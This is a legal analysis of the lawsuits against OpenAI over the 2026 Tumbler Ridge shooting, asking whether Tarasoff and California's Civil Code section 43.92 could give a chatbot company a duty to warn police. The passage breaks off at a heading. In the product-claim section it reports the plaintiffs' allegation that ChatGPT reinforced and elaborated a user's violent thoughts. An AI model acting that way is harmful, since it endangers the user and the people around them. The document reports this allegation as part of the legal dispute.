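# Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter?

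## The flagged account, the shooting and the lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI, the California company that makes ChatGPT, had closed an account of hers because of what she had written there, but it did not tell the police. Survivors, bereaved families and the government of British Columbia are now suing OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. Their main argument is that the company should have told the police.

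Whether OpenAI had to warn police is an open legal question. A person who knows that someone else is dangerous generally has no legal obligation to warn anybody. Courts have made exceptions, most famously in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. The plaintiffs rely on that case. Their negligence claim seeks money for harm they say OpenAI's carelessness caused. It depends on whether OpenAI owed the people of Tumbler Ridge a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care for their safety. If OpenAI owed no such duty, the claim fails, however badly the company handled the account.

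### From the flag to the apology

OpenAI uses automated systems to flag conversations that suggest planned violence, and a safety team called Intelligence and Investigations reviews the flagged accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had identified Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and then banned it for violating the usage policy (Urquhart, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*).

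OpenAI closed the account. It has said that it considered alerting the police but did not, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI calls passing information about a user to a law enforcement agency a referral, and its stated test for one is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The agency here would have been the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

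She first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at her home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School with a long gun and a modified handgun, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and wounded around two dozen other people before killing herself. These details come from Brumfiel's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

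After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative and told them about the closed account and the second one. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that employees had debated a referral to the police the summer before. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a letter to the community, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The first California lawsuits were filed a week later.

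### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

No court has yet tested either side's version of what happened in June 2025. OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that the company found the account, closed it and did not refer it to police. They disagree about most of what happened in between, or OpenAI has not addressed it.

| Point | What OpenAI has said | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
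| The flag | It identified the account in June 2025 and banned it for violating the usage policy. | An automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". |
| The review | It considered alerting the police. | The safety team saw a credible threat of gun violence against real people, and about twelve employees urged a referral to the RCMP. |
| The decision | It made no referral. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, had no part in the decision, and public relations played no role. | Leaders overruled the safety team. The September plaintiffs add that Lehane, or someone in Lehane's chain of command, made the decision and that Altman ratified it. |
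| The second account | It did not know of the account until after the attack. | It failed to act when the shooter returned and carried on her conversations. |

The allegation that the safety team was overruled would hurt OpenAI most in front of a jury, and the company has answered only part of it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane was involved in "our original referral decision". Kwon added that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and rejected any suggestion that those involved do not put safety first. By referring to a "referral decision", Kwon conceded that OpenAI made one. As quoted by Bond, Kwon disputed claims about who took part and what their motives were, but did not say that the safety team had been content to leave the police out of it.

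The plaintiffs' case also has gaps. They make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but cannot yet support it from first-hand knowledge. To support it, they would need evidence from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The figure of about twelve employees needs similar care, because OpenAI's admission that it considered a referral is consistent with a staff that was either nearly unanimous or split.

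Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Brumfiel that the company's failure to contact the authorities did not surprise him. He attributed its conduct to "incompetence and greed". But his time on the team was a year before the account was flagged, so his view of how the company behaves can't settle what happened in June 2025.

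Altman confirmed in his apology that OpenAI did not alert the police to the banned account, and he expressed regret for this. The apology does not show whether OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them, because people often regret failing to do things the law did not require.

### The suits and the parties

Cia Edmonds filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI on 9 March 2026 in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. She sued on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, whom the shooter had gravely wounded at the school. According to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*, Edmonds alleged that the company had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" and did nothing with it. She also alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT in a way that risked making users psychologically dependent on it.

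On 29 April, seven groups of plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Altman in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Gebala was again among them, in the case now called *M.G. v. Altman*, No. 3:26-cv-03704. The father of Abel Mwansa Jr., a 12-year-old who died at the school, also sued, according to Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI*. The families' lawyers are Edelson PC, whose founder Jay Edelson leads the case in the United States, and Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott of Vancouver. The Vancouver firm said the plaintiffs chose California partly because of caps on damages for pain and suffering, GX94 Radio reported.

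Mediation between the parties failed, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that he called the company's exit from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful, and saw the next lawsuits as a result of it. Eby was not neutral, since the province was by then planning to join the litigation.

People who had been at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. These largely repeat the April claims and add the allegations about Lehane, who is not a defendant. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims.

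British Columbia filed its own suit in the same court on 21 September. Niki Sharma, the attorney general, said it would focus on OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement". Like the families, the province alleges that reviewers recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. It also accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". Any money the province wins would go to the community, including towards replacing the school where the shooting took place. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, also reports Sharma's complaint that the company had refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations. In response to the suit, OpenAI expressed sympathy and a commitment to work with governments, but did not address any of the specific allegations.

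### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI has filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the cases early. A defendant can argue in such a motion that the facts alleged, even if true, do not support the claim, or that the case is in the wrong court. An argument that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone is of the first kind, and if the judge accepted it, the negligence claim would be over in her court. If she instead dismissed the cases because they were in the wrong court, the question of duty would be left to a judge elsewhere.

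OpenAI filed its motions in two rounds. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reported a motion on 2 September. The thirty new plaintiffs sued that day, so this motion must have been a response to the April suits. About two weeks later OpenAI filed dozens more motions, as Weichel reported on 18 September in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

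In both rounds, OpenAI argued in almost the same words that California was the wrong forum. In the first, it set British Columbia's interests against California's "generalized interest" in claims against companies headquartered in the state, and it repeated that phrase in the second. OpenAI argued that the witnesses, the police, the doctors and the school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel them to testify.

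Neither report mentions OpenAI arguing that it had no duty to warn. The company made that argument in a Florida federal court, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT, and OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On the reported evidence, then, the two arguments that people tend to pair come from separate lawsuits. The Tumbler Ridge filings may also raise duty, since a motion can carry several grounds and reporters quote the most newsworthy. The Florida motion makes it very likely that OpenAI will contest duty in any court that keeps the Tumbler Ridge cases.

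As far as public reports show, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has not ruled on either ground for dismissal. In her most recent reported decision, on 3 December 2026, she ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs. The Canadian Press mentioned no ruling on dismissal when it covered that order two days later. If she accepts the forum argument, her court may never decide whether *Tarasoff* applies to a chatbot company.

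### The claims

The complaint in *M.G. v. Altman* contains nine claims. The first is negligence for failing to warn the police, which is the claim that *Tarasoff* is meant to support. The others matter because some of them could survive if the first one fell. Edelson PC (2026) names the main kinds of claim across the seven April suits:

- Negligence is the claim that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, above all by keeping from the RCMP what it knew.
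- Wrongful death is the claim of bereaved families for the loss of a relative, so it belongs to the other April suits and not to that of Gebala, who survived.
- Aiding and abetting is the claim that OpenAI assisted the shooter in the attack, a far more serious accusation than carelessness.
- Product liability is the claim that ChatGPT was defective, and that the defect contributed to the harm.

The product claim concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT that the shooter is said to have used. Gebala's lawyers write that OpenAI built it "to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" when it should have challenged them or pointed the user to help. This claim does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversations.

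Lawyers use "failure to warn" for two things, and both appear in lawsuits against OpenAI. In product cases it usually means failing to tell customers that a product is dangerous. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had not warned users about ChatGPT's risks, as Bond reported. The first claim in *M.G. v. Altman* is instead about failing to tell the police that a customer was dangerous.

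Eric Goldman, a professor at Santa Clara University School of Law, does not think courts should hear such claims at all. He told Brumfiel that chatbots are not defective products in the legal sense and that the real issue is free speech. He also doubted that anyone can say with confidence what causes a person to commit an atrocity. His first objection applies only to the product claim, but the second also applies to the negligence claim, because both require the plaintiffs to connect OpenAI's conduct to the deaths.

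### The four elements of negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable person or company would, that the breach caused the harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The arguments over Tumbler Ridge fit fairly neatly under these four elements. We start with damage because it is the least open to dispute.

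Damage is clear for the wounded and the families of the dead, but harder to establish for some of the other plaintiffs. Many of the thirty who sued in September were at the school but were not among the dead or gravely wounded, and the harm to anyone the shooter did not physically injure would be mainly psychological. The province's losses are public costs. Courts are generally more cautious about both kinds of loss than about physical injury.

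To prove causation in a civil case, the plaintiffs must show that a referral in June 2025 would more probably than not have prevented the attack in February 2026. British Columbia's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but "could have" does not meet that standard. The plaintiffs must show what the RCMP would have done with a warning eight months before the attack. The shooter's own choice to kill also complicates the claim. Colin Doyle, a law professor at LMU Loyola Law School, told CBC News that "our legal system disfavors having a company be responsible" for the independent actions of others, according to LMU. His point applies to duty as well as causation, since courts can use either to reject a claim against someone other than the shooter.

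OpenAI's handling of the account bears on whether it breached any duty, including whether it was reasonable to require an imminent threat before calling the police and whether the company applied that test properly. The safety team's alleged recommendation is also relevant to breach. If trained reviewers said that the RCMP should be told and executives refused, a jury could well find the refusal unreasonable. But an internal recommendation does not by itself create a legal duty to protect strangers.

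The remaining element is duty. Unlike the other three, it is a question of law in California, so the judge decides whether it exists, while breach and causation normally go to the jury. On a motion to dismiss, the judge must also assume that the facts alleged are true. She would therefore assume that the safety team urged a referral and that its superiors overruled it, and decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty on those facts. Kwon's denials would not help the company at that stage.

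OpenAI has already defeated one negligence claim on the question of duty. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors sued over the use of their books to train ChatGPT, and their claims included negligence. The court dismissed the negligence claim because the authors had not alleged that OpenAI owed them a legal duty to safeguard their works (Loeb & Loeb, 2024). It did not consider how carefully the company had behaved.

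The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have more than one way to avoid the same result. They can argue that OpenAI had a special relationship with the shooter, meaning a tie that obliges someone to protect others from harm by a third person. This argument rests on *Tarasoff*, a case in which nobody warned a woman about the danger from a therapist's patient. They can also argue that OpenAI's own conduct increased the danger, or that it took on the job of screening for violence and did it carelessly. A court can weigh all of these arguments against the loss of privacy and the false alarms that a general duty to report would cause. If British Columbia's law governs, a judge would have to work through the four elements again under Canadian precedents.

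## The therapist's duty to protect: Tarasoff and its limits

Under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, people generally have no duty to warn of someone else's violence or to control the person who threatens it. This rule comes from a distinction between failing to help someone in danger (nonfeasance) and creating the danger or making it worse (misfeasance). Judges have been slow to impose liability for nonfeasance, partly because it is hard to set a workable rule when fifty people could have helped and none did.

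In a footnote to *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California called this rule "morally questionable" and observed that courts had responded by adding exceptions while leaving the rule in place.

The exceptions are special relationships. American courts usually define these using section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under section 315, a defendant may owe a duty if their relationship with the dangerous person obliges them to control that person's conduct, or if their relationship with the victim gives the victim a right to protection.

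California courts had already applied the exception a few times before 1976. They allowed claims against parents who had not told a babysitter that their child was violent, against the state for placing a dangerous youth in a foster home without telling the foster mother, and against a sheriff who broke a promise to warn someone before releasing a prisoner. In each case the defendant had dealt with both the victim and the dangerous person, whereas Tatiana Tarasoff had never been a patient of the therapists her parents sued.

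### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the University of California at Berkeley's Cowell Memorial Hospital. According to the parents' lawsuit, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tarasoff.

Moore decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and two psychiatrists at the hospital where he worked agreed. He asked the campus police for help, first orally and then in a letter to their chief. Officers picked Poddar up, thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The director of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered them not to detain Poddar.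 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home. On 27 October, soon after she returned, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

The trial judge dismissed the parents' suit, so the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether the facts they alleged could support a claim, and it held that they could. The case went back for trial and the parties later settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits*, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

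*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for a claim about failing to call the police, because Moore did call the police. The parents could instead sue over the failure to warn Tarasoff or someone likely to tell her. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning, doubted that the law should require more than Moore had done. The ruling on Powelson is more helpful to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled its safety team. The court found that Powelson, who supervised Poddar's treatment, had the necessary relationship with Poddar, just as Moore did.

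### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

In its first opinion, in December 1974, the court held that therapists must give a warning whenever they determine, or should determine, that one is essential to avert danger from a patient. Psychiatrists objected strongly. The court reheard the case and, as *Back to the Past in California* recounts, replaced the opinion with a revised one in 1976.

Under the 1976 opinion, a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, alerting people close to the victim, notifying the police or taking some other reasonable step. This gives therapists more discretion than the 1974 rule did. For example, a therapist who decides that a warning would make things worse, and gets the patient into hospital instead, can argue that this was reasonable care. The term "duty to warn" fits the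 1974 opinion, which the court withdrew, but many people still use it for *Tarasoff*, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do in their first claim.

### The majority's reasoning

Justice Tobriner, writing for four of the seven justices, treated legal duties as judges' conclusions that people in a certain position ought to pay for a certain kind of harm, rather than as "discoverable facts of nature". California judges reach that conclusion by weighing factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case. The most important is how foreseeable the harm was. The others include how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the harm, how blameworthy the conduct was, whether liability would prevent future harm, and how much the duty would burden the defendant and the community.

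If foreseeability were always enough to create a duty, the no-duty rule would disappear. Tobriner therefore added that when preventing the harm means controlling another person or warning about them, courts have traditionally also required a special relationship. He did not decide whether such a relationship is always necessary, because he found one between Poddar and his therapists.

Tobriner cited medical cases to show that a relationship with the patient alone could support a duty to outsiders. Courts in other states had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient, when the doctor had missed the diagnosis or had failed to warn the family. In a closer case, from a federal court in North Dakota, the Veterans Administration had sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home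 and killed her. The court held the agency liable although it had no special relationship with the wife.

The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot predict violence and are wrong more often than right. Tobriner answered that a therapist need only predict violence with the skill that other members of the profession ordinarily have, and that a bad outcome would not by itself prove negligence. The prediction problem also did not arise in this case, since Moore and his colleagues had allegedly predicted that Poddar would kill. Tobriner accepted that the duty would lead to some unnecessary warnings, but thought the lives it might save justified them.

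Justice Mosk would have limited liability to cases where the therapist actually predicted violence. He thought that holding therapists liable for violence they should have predicted but didn't would take the law into a "wonderland of clairvoyance", because the profession had no standards for making such predictions.

California's Evidence Code generally keeps what a patient tells a therapist out of court, but the legislature made an exception for when disclosure is necessary to prevent a danger. Tobriner inferred from this that confidentiality was not absolute, and wrote: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." He also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, because patients make many that they never carry out. When disclosure was necessary, the therapist should make it discreetly and protect the patient's privacy as much as possible.

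The short passage on the campus police is probably the part of the opinion most useful to OpenAI. A psychologist had told the officers about the threat, and they detained Poddar but released him. The court still held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. Knowing about a danger and being able to act on it therefore does not by itself create a duty, and OpenAI can argue that it had none unless it had a special relationship with the shooter.

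### Justice Clark's dissent

Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, argued in dissent that the duty would cause a "net increase in violence". He considered confidentiality essential to psychiatric treatment. Without it, he argued, people who feared exposure would not seek help, patients who did come would hold back what the therapist most needed to hear, and a patient whose therapist had informed on him would lose the trust that useful treatment requires. Clark reasoned that some of these people would have become less dangerous with treatment.

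Clark also feared that therapists would lock up too many people. Far more patients make threats than carry them out. A therapist who cannot tell which threats are serious, and who may be liable for a mistake, will issue a warning or have the patient committed to be safe. Clark cited an estimate that institutions already held as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. He also described 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court ruling forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did anything serious enough in the next year to be sent back.

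These figures are good evidence that psychiatrists overpredicted violence. They are weaker evidence against warnings because they concern confinement, which the majority noted usually intrudes on a patient much more than a warning does. Clark's claim about a net increase in violence was a prediction. The majority replied that psychiatrists had made a similar prediction in an earlier case about disclosing patients' records, and that it had not come true. Researchers have since studied how duty-to-warn laws affected homicide rates.

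Clark's other objection was that judges should leave a choice between confidentiality and public safety to elected lawmakers. The legislature had passed a detailed statute on mental health records that allowed therapists to disclose information only in listed situations, and a threat to a private citizen was not among them. The majority held that the statute did not cover Poddar's treatment. OpenAI could make much the same argument as Clark about a duty on chatbot companies.

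### Thompson: a threat against no one in particular

Four years later the court limited *Tarasoff* in a case whose facts resemble a threat against a school. Alameda County had custody of a juvenile offender, identified as James F. He had said that if released he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, but not which child. The county let him go home to his mother on temporary leave and did not tell her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within a day he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

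In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), five justices of the Supreme Court of California held that the county had owed the boy's family no duty to warn anyone. They read *Tarasoff* as a case about a known target and ruled that a duty to warn depends on a threat to a "readily identifiable victim or group of victims who can be effectively warned", whether or not anyone is named. The children of a neighbourhood did not qualify because the majority saw them as part of "a large amorphous public group of potential targets".

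Much of the reasoning was practical. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and the majority thought that warnings about every offender who had made a vague threat would be so frequent that the public would stop listening. It borrowed an example from a law review in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test distinguishes killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test would correctly identify 95 of the 100 killers but also flag 4,995 people who would never kill anyone.

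The majority also doubted that calling the police would help. Because police have no duty to act on a warning, it thought that telling them about a general threat would ordinarily do little for potential victims, and that the accumulating records would divert officers from better work. This reasoning is a problem for plaintiffs whose main complaint is that OpenAI did not call the RCMP. But the majority was considering a stream of notices about released offenders, whereas a single report of one person planning a shooting gives officers something specific to investigate.

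Tobriner dissented from this reading of his own opinion. He thought the duty should not depend on the victim's identity, which matters only to how a defendant should carry the duty out. Even if the county could not tell which child was in danger, it could have told James's mother to keep him away from small children. Tobriner compared this to a doctor's duty to tell a patient not to drive after taking a certain drug, which protects other road users even though the doctor isn't expected to know who they are. His argument is logically persuasive, but only one other justice voted with him.

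*Thompson* involved a public agency, and the justices gave weight to the legislature's decision to run probation and parole programmes despite the risk. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can argue that a private company has no such programme to protect. OpenAI can answer that the majority was interpreting *Tarasoff* itself, and that a company with a huge number of users would face the same large volume of vague threats.

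### Hedlund: the child beside the target

The Supreme Court of California extended the duty again in *Hedlund v. Superior Court* (1983). Two psychologists had treated both LaNita Wilson and Stephen Wilson, an unrelated man. She alleged that Stephen had told them he meant to seriously injure her and that they had not warned her. In April 1979 he shot her while her two-year-old son, Darryl, sat next to her. She threw herself over the boy and saved his life, and Darryl later sued for the psychological harm.

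Four of the seven justices allowed Darryl's claim even though Stephen had never threatened him. They reasoned that a young child is usually near its mother, so a therapist who knows of a threat to the mother should foresee harm to the child. They declined to say whether the duty covers every bystander. *Hedlund* therefore helps the relatives and companions of a target the therapist could identify, but it is of little use when there is no such target.

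The justices also had to decide whether failing to warn was ordinary or professional negligence, because the time limits for suing were different. They chose professional negligence, reasoning that recognising that a patient is dangerous is a form of diagnosis, which is part of the work the state licenses psychologists to do. Anyone who wants to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a company without such a licence has to address that reasoning.

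### Civil Code section 43.92

Two years after *Hedlund*, California's legislature passed Section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which limits when people can sue a psychotherapist over a patient's violence. The law has been in force since 1986, and its current text is on FindLaw.

Subdivision (a) gives psychotherapists immunity from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect others from it, unless the patient has communicated to the therapist "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". Under the safe harbour in subdivision (b), a therapist who has received such a threat is still not liable if he or she made reasonable efforts to communicate it to both the victim and a law enforcement agency.

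Mosk had complained that under *Tarasoff*, a therapist could be liable for a danger that he or she should have recognised. The California Court of Appeal concluded in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004) that the statutory immunity had abolished this kind of liability. A therapist has a duty only if a threat actually leads him or her to believe that the patient may seriously injure somebody.

In *Calderon v. Glick* (2005), a delusional patient had consistently denied that he intended to harm a woman called Maria or her family, and his relatives had reported no threat. A claim for failure to warn the victims was unsuccessful because, according to LexPlug, the statute does not hold therapists liable for failing to predict violence that nobody had threatened.

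The *Ewing* judges took a broader view of who could report a threat. David Goldstein was treating Geno Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer who was distraught because his ex-girlfriend had a new boyfriend, Keith Ewing. Colello's father told Goldstein that his son was thinking of harming Ewing. Goldstein arranged for Colello to enter a hospital, which discharged him the next day against Goldstein's advice. The day after that, Colello killed Ewing and himself. The trial judge found Goldstein immune because Colello had not made the threat to him directly. The appeal judges reversed this and held that a threat counts as a communication from the patient if a close relative passes it on to help with the treatment. The relative must report an actual threat, not just an opinion that the patient is dangerous.

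Smith argued in a law review note on *Ewing* that California had no need to broaden what triggers the duty to warn, because its civil commitment law already gave therapists a way to deal with dangerous patients. But Goldstein had already tried hospitalization, through a voluntary admission, and the hospital let Colello out after a day.

### Why it matters that the statute is an immunity

The complaint in *M.G. v. Altman* presents section 43.92 as a mandatory reporting duty, which is a poor description of the current text. California's mandatory reporting laws, such as those for teachers and doctors who suspect child abuse, order people to make a report and punish those who do not. Section 43.92 contains no such order. It takes liability away from therapists but leaves some in place when there is a serious threat to an identifiable victim. The duty itself still comes from *Tarasoff*. Justia's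 *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist's Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient's Threat*, one of California's standard jury instructions, likewise treats the liability as a product of *Tarasoff* that the statute modifies, and notice to the victim and police as a defence for the therapist to raise.

The plaintiffs' reading was more plausible until 2006, because subdivision (b) then provided that a therapist's duty "shall be discharged by" reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Some courts took this to mean that nothing else could discharge the duty. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2008) describes the result as automatic liability. A therapist who heard a serious threat to an identifiable victim and did not give the warning was liable if violence followed, even if another response had been sensible. In *Ewing v. Northridge Hosp. Med Center* (Justia), a companion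 case about the hospital that discharged Colello, the judges held that a jury needed no expert evidence because the main question was what the therapist had believed.

Therapists' organisations asked the California Legislature to change the law. An early version of their bill, *AB 733* (2005), would have required a threat from the patient "himself or herself", and the legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2005) states that the aim was to overturn *Ewing v. Goldstein*. The current statute doesn't contain those words, so the rule about family members survives. The version that passed, *AB 733* (2006), rewrote subdivision (b) as the present safe harbour. *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) then deleted the word "warn" and renamed the obligation a duty to protect. The legislature declared that this bill changed only the name.

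Section 43.92 gives therapists an immunity and does not impose a duty to report, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs cannot argue that OpenAI broke it by not calling the police. If it did impose that duty, and if it applied to OpenAI, the plaintiffs would have a considerable advantage, because California courts can presume that a defendant who violates a safety law was negligent. Instead, they must first persuade the judge that OpenAI owed a duty at common law. They must then show that reasonable care required a referral to the RCMP, because the statute does not require even a therapist to call the police. A therapist who calls only the police does not qualify for the immunity, which also requires an effort to tell the victim.

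The statute also protects only psychotherapists as the Evidence Code defines them, mostly licensed professionals, so OpenAI gets none of the immunity. The plaintiffs could argue that if the *Tarasoff* duty applies to OpenAI at all, it applies in its original 1976 form, which covers dangers the company should have recognised. But that would hold a software company to a stricter standard than a psychiatrist, and a judge would want a good reason to believe that California's lawmakers would accept such a result. A judge willing to extend *Tarasoff* would more likely adopt the statute's limits too, including the requirement of an identifiable victim.

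### States that refuse the duty and states that go further

Other states quickly took up *Tarasoff*, but not all of them followed it. Texas rejected it in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), in which a patient told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather and later did so. The Texas Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist had no duty to warn the family, even though the patient had identified the victim. State law allowed therapists to tell the police about a dangerous patient but did not require them to, and the judges did not want to turn that permission into a duty.

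Washington has extended the duty furthest, to victims no therapist could have identified in advance. In *Petersen v. State* (1983), its Supreme Court held that a state psychiatrist had to take reasonable precautions to protect anyone whom a patient might foreseeably endanger. Five days after leaving a state hospital, the patient had driven into a stranger's car while under the influence of drugs.

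*Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) applied this broad duty to outpatients. Howard Ashby, a psychiatrist, had treated Jan DeMeerleer on and off for about nine years. DeMeerleer had sometimes talked about killing himself and others, but he had not told Ashby about any plan to harm his former fiancée, Rebecca Schiering, or her children. In July 2010, about three months after his last appointment, he killed Schiering and one of her sons, attacked another son and then killed himself.

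Under the *Thompson* approach, the claim against Ashby would have failed because there was no threat to an identifiable victim, but the Washington court allowed it to proceed. It held that a mental health professional who has a special relationship with an outpatient must meet the profession's standard of care in protecting the patient's foreseeable victims. The court left the jury to decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable victims. A Washington statute required an actual threat to a reasonably identifiable victim, but the court confined it to involuntary commitment decisions.

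*Volk* is the most favorable precedent for anyone suing over a threat against a group, but it doesn't bind a court applying California law. It also does little to help a plaintiff establish a special relationship. The Washington court required a definite, established and continuing relationship between professional and patient, and it justified the duty partly by what a psychiatrist learns during treatment.

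### A threat against "students at my school"

Suppose a patient tells a therapist that he is going to shoot "students at my school", but gives no name or date. Whether the therapist has a duty to protect those students depends largely on which rule a court applies. What Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT may prove more or less specific than this example.

Under *Thompson*, the students would have to be a readily identifiable group whom someone could effectively warn. OpenAI would compare them to the children of James F.'s neighbourhood, who were also limited in number and lived in a known place, and who got no protection. But a school has a list of its students and a principal who can be reached by phone, and it can search bags, lock doors or keep a particular person out. Most of the practical objections in *Thompson* are much weaker when one call reaches everybody at risk. The plaintiffs would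 have the better argument here if the therapist knew which school the patient meant. If not, a court would have to decide how much effort the therapist should have made to find out. The *Tarasoff* majority thought it was sometimes reasonable to expect a moment's reflection, but sometimes unreasonable to expect an independent investigation.

Section 43.92 raises the same problem in slightly different words. The plural "victims" allows for a group, so the outcome would depend on whether the students of one school are "reasonably identifiable". If they are not, the therapist is immune, even if he fully believed that the patient would carry out the threat. If they are, he loses that immunity and the parents can sue under *Tarasoff*, unless he made reasonable efforts to alert both the students, presumably through the school, and the police. The missing date would matter much less. The statute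 requires a serious threat but, unlike OpenAI's own test for a referral, does not require the violence to be imminent, so a therapist could not rely on the lack of a date alone.

The plaintiffs would have a simpler case in Washington. Under *Volk*, the therapist would owe reasonable care to students at the patient's school, because they are foreseeable victims of a threat to shoot students there. A jury would then decide whether the therapist should have called the school or the police, asked the patient more questions or tried to have him committed. The therapist could still tell the jury that he did so little because the threat included no name or date, whereas in California the missing name could end the case before trial.

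## Can the therapist's duty reach a chatbot company?

The plaintiffs in *M.G. v. Altman* want the court to treat OpenAI much as *Tarasoff* treats a therapist. They set out their reasoning in paragraphs 61 to 65 of the complaint, and it comes down to four premises:

1. OpenAI knew that one particular user was dangerous.
2. Anyone who knows of a serious threat to other people has a duty to act on it.
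3. ChatGPT acted as the shooter's therapist, without a licence, and this gave OpenAI a special relationship with her.
4. The people she threatened were identifiable.

The plaintiffs conclude that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. To support this, they need to show either that knowledge alone creates a duty or that ChatGPT was the shooter's therapist, but they don't need to show both.

OpenAI has now argued in the Tumbler Ridge cases, as it has in Florida, that it had no such duty. A less redacted version of its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases became public on 7 December 2026. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's argument that the law did not require it to tell police about the shooter's conversations. OpenAI denies that developing ChatGPT gave it the special duty of a psychotherapist, which it describes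 as arising when a patient clearly threatens a specific person. It can therefore argue both that it was not a therapist and that even a therapist would have had this duty only if the patient had threatened a specific person.

The company also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures may not help the company much yet. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss can read all of a document that the complaint quotes, but in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, warned judges not to let defendants use such documents to dispute facts that the plaintiffs have properly alleged.

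### What OpenAI knew

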